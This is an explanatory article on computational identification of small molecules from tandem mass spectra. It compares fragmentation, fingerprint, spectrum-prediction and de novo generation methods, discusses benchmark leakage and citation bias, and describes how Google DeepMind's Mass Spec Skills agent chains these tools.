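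MetFrag removes each bond of a candidate in turn and repeats the process on the pieces, by default to a depth of two steps. Cutting one bond of a ring only opens it, so a piece comes off only after two cuts. Caffeine has a six-membered ring fused to a five-membered one. To explain its peak at 138.0662, MetFrag has to break two carbon–nitrogen bonds in the larger ring, which removes a nitrogen with its methyl group and the neighbouring carbon with its oxygen as methyl isocyanate. The remaining C6H7N3O has a mass of 137.0589, and the proton that carries the charge brings it to 138.0662.

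Isocaffeine explains this peak equally well. It is an isomer of caffeine with the same six-membered ring, but its third methyl group is attached to the other nitrogen of the five-membered ring. The same two cuts release the same piece and leave C6H7N3O, so MetFrag gives both molecules the same score for the peak. The peak at 110.0713 does not distinguish them either, because the carbon monoxide can come from the six-membered ring in both molecules.

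Ruttkies and colleagues give the score as a sum over all the peaks that a candidate explains:

score = Σ (relative mass^1.84 × relative intensity^0.59) / (bond energy)^0.47

The bond energy is the total energy needed to break the bonds that were cut. If several fragments fit one peak, MetFrag uses the one with the lowest bond energy. MetFrag's developers chose the exponents by testing on reference spectra. Doubling a peak's mass multiplies its contribution by about 3.6, doubling its intensity multiplies it by 1.5, and doubling the bond energy divides it by 1.4. Heavy fragments therefore count most, as in some library searches. MetFrag then rescales the scores so that the best candidate scores 1.

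Atoms can move from one part of an ion to another before a fragment breaks off. *Computational mass spectrometry for small molecules* explains that programs cannot predict these rearranged fragments by cutting bonds alone. Programmers have to add each rearrangement by hand, and the original MetFrag had five rules for them. Programs can instead predict fragments from a catalogue of known reactions. Mass Frontier, a commercial program, has more than 100,000 rules for such reactions, but the same review judges that even the best catalogues contain only a tiny part of the rules chemists would need.

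Some spectra also contain too little information for any method of this kind to work. If the only tall peak comes from a loss of water, it fits most candidates that contain oxygen.

Ranking gets even harder as the database grows. On a set of 102 compounds, the original MetFrag gave the correct structure a median rank of 8 when it searched PubChem as of February 2006, which yielded an average of 338 candidates per compound. With the 2009 version of PubChem, which yielded an average of 2,508, the median rank worsened to 31.5. When Wolf and colleagues searched KEGG, most of the correct structures ranked in the top three.

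### CSI:FingerID: predicting what the molecule contains

CSI:FingerID, which is part of SIRIUS, uses the spectrum to predict a molecular fingerprint instead of breaking the candidates apart. The fingerprint is a long list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether the molecule contains a carboxylic acid group or a ring with two nitrogen atoms. For each property, a classifier trained on spectra of known compounds makes a prediction from the spectrum and its fragmentation tree. The program computes the same properties for each candidate directly from its structure, so the candidates don't need reference spectra. It ranks them by how well their fingerprints match the predicted one, giving more weight to properties that the classifiers predict reliably.

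The individual predictions need not be very good. Bright Giant, the company behind SIRIUS, quotes the chemist M. A. Skinnider in *The conceptual leap of SIRIUS structure annotation* (2024). He credits CSI:FingerID with the insight that many weakly accurate predictions can together single out a molecule. Suppose each property is predicted correctly 70% of the time and two candidates differ in 30 properties. If the errors are independent, most of the 30 predictions favour the right candidate about 98% of the time. This falls to 78% if the candidates differ in only three properties, and to 70% if they differ in one. Close isomers such as caffeine and isocaffeine remain difficult because they differ in so few properties. Real errors are not independent, so the gain from combining predictions is smaller in practice.

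Newer programs replace the classifiers with neural networks. One of them, MIST, predicts the fingerprint from peaks labelled with their formulas, so it needs the molecule's formula as an input. More accurate fingerprints do not always give better rankings. *On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry* (2026) reports that the best value of one model setting for fingerprint accuracy differed drastically from the best value for ranking candidates. A mostly correct fingerprint can still rank candidates badly if its errors are in the few properties that distinguish them.

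### CFM-ID, ICEBERG and GLACIER: predicting the whole spectrum

MetFrag uses the height of a measured peak only as a weight and does not predict how tall the peak should be. This discards useful evidence, since two isomers can produce the same fragments in different proportions. A third group of programs therefore predicts a complete spectrum, including intensities, for each candidate. The measured spectrum is then compared with the predicted spectra as in an ordinary library search.

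CFM-ID treats fragmentation as a chain of random steps. At each step, an ion either stays whole or breaks into one of several smaller ions, with probabilities learned from measured spectra. The probability of each ion after several steps gives the predicted height of its peak.

ICEBERG, a neural network from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, consists of two models. One starts from the intact molecule and builds a graph of its most plausible fragments. The other predicts the intensity of each fragment and how many hydrogen atoms it gains or loses. Wang, Manjrekar and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Spectral Prediction for Structure Elucidation with Tandem Mass Spectrometry*, describe an improved version that also accounts for collision energy. They tested it on protonated molecules from the 2020 NIST library, with isomers from PubChem as the competing candidates. It ranked the right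 structure first for 40.0% of the spectra, up from 25.1% for the earlier version, and in the top ten for 92%. When no test molecule shared its core skeleton with a training molecule, it ranked the right structure first for 33.5%.

They also used ICEBERG on real unknowns. In one study, an unidentified signal at m/z 198.1238 in blood plasma was less common in people with persistent symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The researchers picked C9H15N3O2 as the most plausible of the formulas SIRIUS proposed, and PubChem had 8,413 structures with that formula. ICEBERG predicted each structure's spectrum at five collision energies. The top candidate was hercynine, a compound linked to eating mushrooms. The researchers bought a hercynine standard, and its retention time and spectrum matched those of the unknown.

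*FraGNNet* (2024), another model that predicts spectra from fragments, also estimates how much of the signal its fragments will not explain, which could help users spot unreliable predictions.

The newest of these models is *GLACIER* (Wang, Wang and Coley, 2026), from the MIT group that developed MIST and ICEBERG. Its design is borrowed from object detection, in which a network finds all the objects in a photograph in a single pass. GLACIER takes a molecule's graph of atoms and bonds and predicts the fragments together with their contributions to the spectrum. It doesn't need a separate model to list the fragments first, and it runs nearly eight times faster than the group's earlier two-stage model. The speed matters when identifying one unknown requires tens of thousands of predictions.

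GLACIER ranked the right structure first for 52.5% of the spectra in a test on the 2020 NIST library, compared with 33.2% for the best earlier method. Much of that improvement came from extra training to distinguish the right structure from competing ones, without which GLACIER's figure was 38.5%.

### How often the right structure comes first

Developers test their own programs on data they choose, so independent tests are especially useful. *Molecular Formula Identification with SIRIUS* named the lack of open test data as an obstacle to the whole field. One response was CASMI, the Critical Assessment of Small Molecule Identification, a contest in which the organisers release spectra and withhold the compounds' identities until the teams have submitted their answers. It ran six times between 2012 and 2022.

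The 2016 round had 208 challenges for automated methods. According to *Critical Assessment of Small Molecule Identification 2016*, the best programs using only the spectrum ranked the right structure first in just over 30% of the challenges and in the top ten in about half. In a separate category, teams could also use any other information, such as how often publications mention a compound. The best result in that category was the right structure ranked first in 70% of the challenges and in the top ten in over 80%.

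Hoffmann, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *MAD HATTER Correctly Annotates 98% of Small Molecule Tandem Mass Spectra*, later tested CSI:FingerID on the 127 positive-ion spectra from that round. They gave it the true formula and kept each test structure out of its training data. It ranked the right structure first for 49.6% of the spectra, with an average of about 1,900 PubChem isomers to rank per spectrum.

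The most widely used test today is MassSpecGym, a public benchmark with 17,556 test spectra. Its training set excludes molecules that are identical or similar to those in the test set. Turning any test molecule into a training molecule would require changing at least about ten bonds. This separation makes the benchmark harder than CASMI in one respect, but it is also easier in another because each spectrum comes with at most 256 candidates.

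MassSpecGym has two kinds of candidate list. The same-mass lists contain structures that fit the precursor mass, whatever their formula, while the isomer lists contain only structures with the correct formula. The table gives the share of spectra for which each method ranked the correct structure first.

| Method | Same-mass list | Isomer list |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Xue and colleagues' two-stage system, no formula given | 31.1% | – |
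| MIST, with a predicted formula | 32.1% | – |
| MIST, with the true formula | 52.8% | 40.3% |
| ICEBERG | 64.0% | 36.2% |
| GLACIER | 70.0% | 39.5% |

The isomer results, the MIST results and the random baselines come from Liu and colleagues. GLACIER's developers report the 70.0% and the 64.0% before it. A later version of *Neural Spectral Prediction for Structure Elucidation with Tandem Mass Spectrometry* gives a third result for ICEBERG, 46% in first place and 86% in the top ten. A figure for "accuracy on MassSpecGym" therefore means little unless the author names the candidate list. Other choices also matter, such as how to fill in missing collision energies. ICEBERG and GLACIER need these values, but about half of the test spectra have none recorded, so Liu and colleagues had to estimate them.

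GLACIER does much worse when every candidate has the right formula, because a same-mass list contains few other candidates with that formula. When Liu and colleagues removed the candidates with the wrong formula from these lists and picked one of the rest at random, they were right 13% of the time. Most of the candidates in a same-mass list are easy to reject, because molecules with different formulas tend to give fragments of different masses. In an isomer list, every candidate has the right formula, so the program has to tell the structures apart by which fragments form and how abundant they are. GLACIER's score of about 40% on isomer lists is the better guide to that ability.

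### What the true formula is worth

In practice, the chemist doesn't know the true formula and has to predict it. Liu and colleagues measured how much this lowers accuracy by running MIST twice on the same-mass lists. MIST ranked the right structure first for 52.8% of the spectra when given the true formula, and for 32.1% when given the top prediction of MIST-CF, a neural network that ranks formulas.

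The system in *Auditing two-stage MS/MS molecular retrieval on MassSpecGym v1.5* (Xue, Wu and Zhang, November 2026) avoids the problem by using no formula. It first converts the spectrum with DreaMS and compares the result with the fingerprints of all the candidates. Then it reorders the best 20, partly by cutting their bonds and checking which peaks the pieces could explain, much as MetFrag does. A peak that most of the 20 can explain gets little weight, so a water loss no longer decides the ranking. This second stage raised the rate at which the correct structure ranked first from 21.0% to 31.1%.

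That is slightly below MIST with a predicted formula, but the right structure is among the top 20 for 72.6% of the spectra, compared with 60.9% for MIST. One likely reason is that MIST can rank the right structure very low if it receives a wrong formula. The system that doesn't use a formula may be better for a chemist who plans to inspect several candidates by hand.

Errors in these searches also tend to recur when the same compound is measured again. In tests by Xue and colleagues, the first stage of their system was wrong on every spectrum for 64% of molecules with at least four spectra each. Accuracy depends heavily on whether the training data contain close relatives of the molecule. Xue and colleagues took 200 molecules with close relatives in the training data, removed those relatives and retrained the first stage. It then placed the right structure in the top 20 for 62.0% of spectra,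 compared with 91.0% when they instead removed the same number of less similar spectra.

### Long lists and close isomers

Benchmark lists of 256 candidates are short compared with PubChem, which can contain tens of thousands of structures for a single formula. A program that ranks the right structure first among 256 isomers may well rank a wrong one higher when it searches all the PubChem structures with that formula.

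The difficulty depends on how similar the candidates are as well as on the length of the list. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) describes how the candidate lists in MassSpecGym change with the mass of the molecule. Light molecules have many structurally diverse isomers in the database, whereas heavy molecules have fewer, more similar ones.

The case studies by Wang, Manjrekar and colleagues illustrate both situations. Hercynine ranked first among 8,413 candidates. A heavier signal from the same trauma study, at m/z 538.3873, had only 55 candidates, but the correct structure, a lipid called LPC 19:0, ranked second. The researchers chose it over the top candidate because it contained a chemical group typical of a lipid family with known links to mental disorders. They then confirmed the identification with a standard.

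A smaller database also helps by leaving out compounds that the sample is unlikely to contain. Ruttkies and colleagues report that in the early CASMI rounds, smaller and more specific databases greatly improved the chance of ranking the right answer highly. However, a search limited to human metabolites cannot find a pesticide.

### Should a well-known compound rank higher?

The 2016 version of MetFrag can favor compounds that people have written about. It looks up how many publications and patents mention each candidate, and divides each count by the highest in the list. It adds the result to the fragment score, with a weight the user can set. Ruttkies and colleagues argue that a widely used substance is more likely to turn up in the environment, and that a metabolite with many papers has probably been found in biological samples before. Because the counts don't depend on the spectrum, they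 can also help when the fragments are uninformative.

Ruttkies and colleagues searched PubChem with 473 spectra. Using fragments alone, MetFrag ranked the right structure first 30 times and CFM-ID 43 times. When MetFrag also used references and retention times, it ranked the right structure first 336 times (71%), and 420 times (89%) with candidates from ChemSpider, another large database. These results look like a strong case for adding this information, but Ruttkies and colleagues warn that the method favours known compounds and needs caution.

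Hoffmann and colleagues, from the group behind SIRIUS, criticized the idea with a parody. Their program, Mad Hatter, combines the CSI:FingerID score with deliberately absurd facts from each candidate's PubChem record, such as its melting point and the number of words beginning with "u" in its description. On the 127 CASMI spectra, this raised the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 76.4%, higher than the winning entry of 2016. When they replaced the measured spectra with random peaks, Mad Hatter was still right 71.7% of the time.

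It works because well-known compounds have long PubChem records and are overrepresented in spectral libraries. The absurd facts show which candidate is well known, and in a test drawn from a spectral library, that candidate is usually correct.

MassSpecGym has the same bias. Liu and colleagues ranked the candidates in the isomer lists by PubChem's default order, without using the spectrum. The first candidate was right 50.0% of the time, well above the rates for MIST, ICEBERG and GLACIER. A model can learn some of this bias without citation counts. Xue and colleagues trained a model on the candidates alone, and it was right for 7.9% of the same-mass lists, compared with 0.4% for random choice.

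Other flaws in the benchmark have inflated scores even more. In an early version, the right answers were written in a slightly different text format from the wrong ones. A model that used only the format found the right structure 99.7% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 8.2% once Liu and colleagues made the formats uniform. They found problems in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported MassSpecGym results in the period they checked.

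Using citation counts to rank candidates puts uncommon compounds at a disadvantage. PubChem has 8,384 structures with the formula C17H21NO4. One is cocaine, with 35,200 citations, and more than 8,100 of the others have none. If MetFrag scores candidates only on fragments and citations, weighted equally, cocaine gets 1 point for its citations. An uncited structure with a perfect fragment score also gets only 1 point in total, so it cannot outrank cocaine whatever the spectrum. Scopolamine, a medicine for motion sickness with about 8,900 citations, gets 0.25 points for them, so its fragment score must exceed cocaine's by more than 0.75 to outrank it.

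Chemists therefore cannot use results from library compounds, including the 71%, to judge how well the method will do on a sample with many obscure compounds. Prior knowledge can still be useful, despite the parody. In a toxicology laboratory, cocaine is far more likely than an uncited isomer that someone once made for a patent, and ignoring this would produce worse answers. But when a chemist is searching for new compounds from a soil bacterium, favoring well-known compounds hides the new ones.

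Evidence about the particular sample is a safer guide than how well known a compound is. When Wang, Manjrekar and colleagues studied how the pesticide thiophanate methyl breaks down in water, ICEBERG's top candidates for one product were very similar. Only the first, carbendazim, still contained the pesticide's benzene ring, and a standard confirmed the identification. The ring argument relies on knowing what was in the flask, and Hoffmann and colleagues explicitly exempt such information from their criticism.

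A laboratory that uses citation counts should report them separately from the spectrum score. In one CASMI challenge, CSI:FingerID correctly ranked methyl 2-pyrazinecarboxylate first, but Mad Hatter replaced it with the better-known 4-nitroaniline. An analyst who saw only the combined score would not know that a different compound had the best spectrum score.

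## Proposing structures that are in no database

Database retrieval can only return a structure that someone has already recorded. In de novo generation, the program writes the structure itself from the spectrum, usually with the molecular formula as a second input. *Exploring the “Dark Matter” of Human Chemistry* (2026), an article from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), estimates that there are 10⁸⁰ possible small molecules, whereas PubChem holds about 10⁸. No program can score so many structures one by one, so a generator has to build a likely molecule piece by piece.

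Most generators write molecules as text. In SMILES, a common notation, caffeine is CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C)C(=O)N2C. Letters stand for atoms (hydrogens are omitted), an equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose side branches, and a repeated digit marks two atoms that bond to close a ring. Deleting the first C removes a methyl group, which turns caffeine into theophylline, so one wrong character usually makes the answer wrong.

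### Why generators work in two stages

The most direct design is a single network that turns spectra into text. Training it requires spectra of many different known molecules, but few are available. MassSpecGym, the benchmark from the previous section, contains 231,000 spectra but only 29,000 molecules (Bushuiev, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2024). Liu and colleagues' leaderboard for the benchmark includes two networks of this kind, and neither got any test structure right, even with ten attempts per spectrum.

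Most current generators split the task between two neural networks. The encoder predicts a molecular fingerprint from the spectrum, as CSI:FingerID and MIST do for database retrieval, and the decoder generates a structure that fits the fingerprint. Software can calculate the fingerprint of any structure, so the decoder can learn from molecules whose spectra have never been measured. *DiffMS* (2025), which describes one such generator, contrasts the tens of thousands of available spectrum–structure pairs with a virtually infinite supply of fingerprint–structure pairs.

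*MSNovelist* (Stravs, Dührkop and colleagues, 2022) made this design popular. On 3,863 GNPS spectra of structures absent from its training data, the program ranked the right structure first for 25% and had it among its candidates for 45%. But accuracy depended heavily on the test. In later comparisons, the MSNovelist decoder with MIST as its encoder was right for 5.4% of the spectra in NPLIB1, a smaller set of natural products, and for none in MassSpecGym.

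### How FRIGID and MS-GPT produce and rank candidates

*FRIGID* (Bohde, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator from MIT and Texas A&M University that writes structures as text. It takes the formula and a fingerprint of 4,096 properties predicted by MIST. A statistical model estimates the text's length from the formula, and FRIGID starts with that many blanks. At each step it proposes a piece of text for every blank and keeps the one with the highest confidence, until all the blanks are filled. It discards structures with the wrong formula and ranks the rest by how well their fingerprints match the predicted one.

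FRIGID then tries to repair its best candidates with ICEBERG, the model that predicts a spectrum from a structure. Suppose the unknown is caffeine and one candidate is an isomer with an ethyl and a methyl group in place of caffeine's three methyl groups. If ICEBERG predicts that this isomer loses ethylene (C2H4), the simulated spectrum has a peak at m/z 167.0564 that the measured one lacks. FRIGID lowers the score of every atom in the fragment that produces that peak and raises the score of atoms in fragments that match measured peaks. It then blanks out some of the text that represents low-scoring atoms and fills it in again.

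These repairs increased FRIGID's running time on NPLIB1 from about 6.6 seconds per spectrum to 86. In the corrected MassSpecGym results, ten rounds of repair raised the share of spectra with the correct structure ranked first only from 8.21% to 9.05%.

*MS-GPT* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the step between the two networks. MIST gives a probability for each property in the fingerprint, but the decoder needs a yes or no. Earlier generators applied one cut-off to all the probabilities. If MIST gives a probability of 0.45 that a molecule has a methyl group on a certain ring, a cut-off of 0.5 removes that group from the fingerprint, and the decoder is unlikely to include it in the structure.

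MS-GPT instead uses 20 cut-offs, producing up to 20 different fingerprints. Zhao and colleagues chose the range so that the average number of properties in a fingerprint runs from somewhat below to somewhat above that of real molecules. The decoder writes five structures for each fingerprint, one piece of text at a time, for a total of 100. The program then ranks them by whether they have the right formula, how often the decoder wrote them, and how well they fit MIST's probabilities. On NPLIB1, a version with 20 cut-offs was right for 15.9% of the spectra, compared with 13.7% for the best single cut-off. Further training on MIST's imperfect fingerprints raised the 15.9% to 17.1%.

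Both decoders were trained on structures from the same collection of about a billion. According to Asher and colleagues, the two groups used between 100 million and 230 million of them.

### How MassSpecGym separates test molecules from training molecules

MassSpecGym's de novo task has two versions, one with only the spectrum as input and an easier one that also supplies the true formula. A generator may submit several ranked structures. An answer counts as correct if it connects the atoms in the right way, whatever their arrangement in space. When Liu and colleagues also required the right spatial arrangement, which MS/MS often cannot determine, FRIGID's score fell from 9.05% to 4.97%.

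Earlier benchmarks only kept identical structures out of the training data, so a test molecule could have a near-duplicate there. MassSpecGym sets a minimum distance between the two sets:

distance = bonds in A + bonds in B − 2 × bonds in their largest shared part

Not counting bonds to hydrogen, caffeine has 15 bonds and theophylline has 14, and all 14 of theophylline's bonds also occur in caffeine. The distance between the two molecules is therefore 15 + 14 − 2 × 14 = 1. A benchmark that separates only identical structures could train a model on theophylline and test it on caffeine. MassSpecGym requires a distance of at least 10 between molecules in different sets, so these two have to be in the same set.

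This protection covers only the benchmark's own spectra. Developers also train the decoders on outside collections of structures, typically removing only exact matches to the test molecules. If caffeine is a test molecule, the training data can still contain theophylline and all of caffeine's other close relatives.

### What the corrections did to the scores

The largest correction is to *One Small Step with Fingerprints, One Giant Leap* (Neo, Lim and colleagues, 2025). The paper combined MIST with an existing decoder, MolForge, and reported ranking the right structure first for 31% of MassSpecGym's spectra, a tenfold improvement on earlier methods. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the system and got 31.75% when it processed spectra in batches of 24, but 10.73% when it processed them one at a time.

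Processing spectra in a batch should not change the results. To process several together, software adds empty entries to the shorter spectra until all have the same length. The network should ignore these entries, but an error in the published MIST code gave them extra weight. Liu and colleagues suspect that test data had also leaked into training, because the affected copy of MIST, which several projects had reused, predicted fingerprints so accurately in batches. They could not reproduce its results by following the documented training procedure. With a newly trained encoder, the system's score fell to 3.29%.

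FRIGID's score on MassSpecGym also fell by half. Its first version reported 18.29%, with an encoder trained partly on simulated spectra of PubChem molecules. The developers had left out the test molecules but had selected others that closely resembled them. With an encoder trained on a set chosen without reference to the test molecules, FRIGID scored 9.05%.

Training on simulated spectra helps a great deal, and it is legitimate if developers choose the molecules independently of the test. Liu and colleagues used the simulator GLACIER to make spectra for four million molecules and added them to MIST's training data. On the isomer lists from the retrieval task, MIST's first choice was then correct 40.3% of the time, up from 9.6%. Adding simulated spectra of the test molecules raised this to 43.2%, and also training GLACIER on the test spectra raised it to 47.0%. Such leakage is easy to overlook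 because MIST never receives a measured test spectrum.

The table gives the corrected results, all with the true formula as input.

| System | MassSpecGym, ranked first | MassSpecGym, in top ten | NPLIB1, ranked first | NPLIB1, in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSNovelist with MIST | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.40% | 11.04% |
| DiffMS | 2.30% | 4.25% | 8.34% | 15.44% |
| MolForge with MIST | 3.29% | 5.65% | 5.62% | 11.36% |
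| FRIGID | 9.05% | 12.23% | 14.16% | 25.27% |
| MS-GPT | 10.22% | 13.21% | 17.09% | 27.59% |

Asher and colleagues, who ran their experiments in August 2026, put the best accuracy on this task much higher, at 23.9%, citing the FRIGID and MS-GPT papers. That figure probably predates the change of encoder, since Zhao and colleagues now report 10.22% with the encoder that Liu and colleagues recommend.

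Developers have accepted at least some of the criticism. Five of FRIGID's seven authors also worked on the audit, and the revised FRIGID paper gives the lower score. Zhao and colleagues use the corrected scores for FRIGID and MolForge in their comparison. Liu and colleagues note that the corrections hardly change how the methods rank. The corrections matter more to a chemist who wants to know how often a generator is right, because one correct answer in ten is very different from one in three.

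Even these scores depend on the chemist knowing the formula. *MARLIN* (2026) tests generators on NPLIB1 without giving them the true formula, and the predicted formula was right for only 79.0% of the spectra.

### In what sense is a generated structure new?

A benchmark can't directly test whether a generator finds unknown molecules, because scoring an answer requires knowing the right one. Developers approximate this test by withholding known molecules from the training data. But if a decoder was trained on 100 million structures, those may include one very close to a withheld molecule.

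In an example that Liu and colleagues found, MIST predicted a poor fingerprint, with a similarity of 0.61 to the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, but the decoder still produced exactly the right molecule. The decoder's training data contained a molecule whose fingerprint had a similarity of 0.98 to the target's and differed from it in a single property. MIST had predicted that property correctly, so a slight change to a known structure was enough. Across the benchmark, accuracy was substantially higher for test molecules with such close matches in the training data.

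Zhao and colleagues also grouped test molecules by their similarity to the closest training structure with the same formula. On MassSpecGym, MS-GPT's accuracy rose steadily with similarity. On NPLIB1 it rose at first, but the rate of correct first choices fell slightly in the most similar group, so copying near-duplicates does not explain all of MS-GPT's success. The spectrum matters too, since accuracy on both benchmarks rose sharply with the quality of the predicted fingerprint. This would not happen if the decoder merely wrote common molecules with the right formula.

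Asher and colleagues also gave generators to an agent as tools, but first ran them alone on 50 well-documented compounds and 50 with no linked publications. MS-GPT ranked the right structure first for 48% of the documented compounds and 18% of the others, and FRIGID did so for 24% and 6%. The documented compounds had closer relatives in the encoder's training data, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups. All four percentages are probably too high, because the training data seems, from its description, to be the set behind FRIGID's original score.

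A third generator in the same test, LSM-GEN from the company Matterworks, correctly identified 16 of the 50 undocumented compounds (32%). Its decoder was trained on 50 million structures, none with a fingerprint similarity of 0.7 or more to a test molecule. This is the best evidence that a decoder can generate a molecule without having been trained on a near-copy, but the sample is small, and the encoder's training data still included close relatives of the test molecules. A cleaner test would remove these from both networks' training data. Liu and colleagues have released two sets of structures for training decoders in this way.

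A generated structure can be absent from every database, but when it is correct, it is likely to be a variation on known molecules. Such variations can still cover many natural compounds, because living things also make many compounds by modifying others. *Advances in decomposing complex metabolite mixtures* describes an example that predates the current generators. Chemists started from known sarpagine alkaloids, a family of plant compounds, and had a computer apply reactions known to occur in that family, such as adding a methyl group or an oxygen atom. This led them to five new alkaloids, which they isolated and confirmed by nuclear magnetic resonance.

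Martin, Bittremieux and Hassoun (2025), in *Molecular Structure Discovery for Untargeted Metabolomics*, automated a similar idea. Their program finds a known molecule whose spectrum resembles the unknown's and applies biochemical reaction rules to it. It assigned the correct structure in 24.2% of the cases they examined. This can't be compared directly with MS-GPT's 10.22%, because the program needs a suitable known molecule as a starting point. For an unknown one reaction away from a known compound, explicit rules have the advantage of showing a chemist which reaction the program proposes.

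If the compound is already in PubChem, retrieval is better. GLACIER's first choice from MassSpecGym's isomer lists was correct about four times as often as MS-GPT's first choice on the same spectra, although the lists always contained the right answer. A generator is most useful when retrieval has returned nothing convincing.

### DeepMet and the search for mammalian metabolites

DeepMet, a model that does not start with a spectrum, provides the strongest case of invented structures leading to real discoveries. *Language model-guided anticipation and discovery of mammalian metabolites* introduced it in Nature on 14 January 2026. Hantao Qiang and Michael Skinnider led the work, according to Ludwig Cancer Research's *Ludwig Link* (2026).

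The researchers trained DeepMet on the SMILES strings of about 2,000 known mammalian metabolites and had it generate new, similar molecules. DeepMet also scores how likely each structure is to occur in mammals. Other software then predicted the structures' spectra, and the researchers compared measured spectra with the resulting millions of structure–spectrum pairs. In effect, they built a database of plausible but unrecorded metabolites and searched it by ordinary retrieval.

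To test whether DeepMet could predict real metabolites, the researchers withheld many known ones from its training data. Its most frequent predictions matched withheld metabolites about 29% of the time, Amii reports. Some of the others may be real metabolites that nobody has found yet, so the share of correct predictions could be higher.

Researchers used DeepMet to discover 36 previously unrecognized metabolites in mouse tissues and human body fluids. TUM's *DeepMet usage by Michael Skinnider* describes how chemists can turn a prediction into a discovery. They synthesize the predicted molecule and then look for it in biological samples, using the synthetic compound as the reference standard. "Unrecognized" means that nobody knew the molecule was a mammalian metabolite. It could still have been in PubChem, for example because someone had once made it in a laboratory.

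DeepMet was deliberately trained on a small set containing only metabolites, while FRIGID and MS-GPT learned from general collections of molecules, most of which no animal makes. This narrows DeepMet's search but makes it a poor choice for identifying an industrial pollutant. In *DEEPNET-LLM*, Melnik, Semenov and colleagues (2026) similarly restrict their search to close relatives of known metabolites, and report that this makes accurate predictions possible.

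*De Novo Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra* (Schneider, Kholmanskikh and colleagues, 2026) recommends using generators to supply hypotheses alongside library search and retrieval. A chemist can check a generated shortlist against the adduct, the retention time and what is known about the organism's metabolism. A candidate that passes remains at level 3 until chemists synthesize the compound or isolate enough of it for nuclear magnetic resonance. Fei Wang, one of DeepMet's developers, says identifying a single new metabolite without such a model can take months or years.

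## What Mass Spec Skills does and how Google DeepMind tested it

To run the methods described so far, chemists have to install the programs, move files between them and choose the settings. With Mass Spec Skills, an agent does this work. According to *准确率从 4% 暴涨至 97%！谷歌 DeepMind 给 AI 装上“化学外挂”，解锁质谱分析技能* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Google built Mass Spec Skills with analytical chemists on top of the research community's open-source tools.

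### Antigravity and the contents of a skill

Antigravity is an application the user installs on a computer. The user types a request, and the language model replies with a command, such as a database query or a few lines of code. Antigravity executes the command and returns the output to the model, which then chooses the next command. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. In a search for new antibiotics on the same platform, the researchers set the biological goal and control the strategy, while the agent searches databases, analyses structures and pulls together the literature, according to IT之家's *谷歌Antigravity平台加速抗菌肽新药研发* (2026).

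A general language model may be able to describe PubChem but lack the exact details needed to query it. A skill supplies such details. Each skill in *science-skills*, a public Google DeepMind repository, is a folder that contains an instruction file called SKILL.md, scripts and sometimes reference documents. Kohli and Matias write in *Gemini for Science* that the collection draws on more than 30 life-science databases and tools.

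The instruction file opens with a short description of when the agent should use the skill. Tessl, a website that catalogues skills, lists many of these descriptions. The skill for AlphaFold, a database of predicted protein structures, is only for requests that include a protein's accession number, and the agent must ask for the number if it is missing. The skill for bioRxiv, an archive of biology papers, limits keyword searches to periods of one to four weeks because longer ones can time out. Without this instruction, an agent might fail several times before discovering the limit.

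For chemistry, the scripts probably matter more than the instructions, because they add up atomic masses correctly every time. A language model that does the sum in its own text can get a digit wrong, and an error in the third decimal place is enough to select the wrong formula.

Google DeepMind uses the same approach in drug design. *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a sister product, Cheminformatics Skills, three weeks before the release of Mass Spec Skills. *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시* (박, 2026) explains that the language model plans the work, searches databases and reasons about the results, while RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, does the calculations on molecules. The skills also include good practices, such as testing a predictive model on data newer than its training data.

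Running a method properly does not guarantee a good result. In the demonstration of Cheminformatics Skills, the agent trained four models to predict the potency of drug candidates. On 15 to 17 compounds held back for testing, the models had R² values of 0.38, 0.26, 0.20 and −0.16, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Similarly, a fragmentation program that cannot separate certain isomers still cannot do so when an agent runs it correctly.

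Users can adapt the skills in Google DeepMind's repository, but they have to copy a skill to their own folder first because updates overwrite changes made inside the installed plugin. The repository may not contain everything that runs in Antigravity. On 4 November 2026, 박 found skills there for querying PubChem and ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, but not the new skills based on RDKit.

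### One spectrum from request to report

IT之家 reports that a chemist using Mass Spec Skills describes the task and the instrument's tolerance in ordinary language, and the agent links the necessary skills. For example, a chemist with the three caffeine peaks from the herbal medicine study, at m/z 195.0867, 138.0656 and 110.0711, might list them, state that the ions are positive and the tolerance is 10 ppm, and ask which compound produced them.

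The table lists the steps in the order chemists traditionally follow. The last column gives the strongest claim each step can support on the Schymanski scale.

| Step | Established method | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the peaks | Noise removal | None |
| Search for a matching spectrum | Library matching | Level 2a, a probable structure |
| Work out the formula | Exact-mass calculation | Level 4, a formula |
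| Collect candidates with that formula | Query of a public structure database | Level 4, a formula |
| Compare candidates with the peaks | In-silico fragmentation | Level 3, a tentative structure |
| Write a report | An analyst's record of the evidence | Same as the evidence it contains |

Caffeine is in all the large libraries, so the second step would normally be enough. If the library had no caffeine spectrum, the agent would go on to work out the formula. The formulas of caffeine and methyl glucoside, a sugar derivative, both fit the precursor's mass within a tolerance of 10 ppm, but the fragments rule out methyl glucoside's.

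The precursor's measured mass is closer to that of the sugar formula than to caffeine's. If the chemist had overestimated the instrument's accuracy and set a tolerance of 3 ppm, the calculation would have kept only the wrong formula. An experienced analyst would notice that none of the fragments fit this formula and would widen the tolerance. An agent could do the same, but it is unclear from the press reports whether this one questions a tolerance set by the user.

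Next, the agent retrieves the known structures with caffeine's formula and simulates how each would fragment. IT之家 describes this step as simulating bond breaking, which MetFrag also does. If the skill does nothing more, caffeine and isocaffeine get the same score. The agent would then need other evidence to choose between them, such as the sample having come from a plant known to contain caffeine.

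The final report sets out the chain of evidence so that a chemist can check it. Chemists can also run each step separately, for example to remove noise from a spectrum, label its peaks or compare two isomers. None of the steps can produce a level 1 identification without a reference standard.

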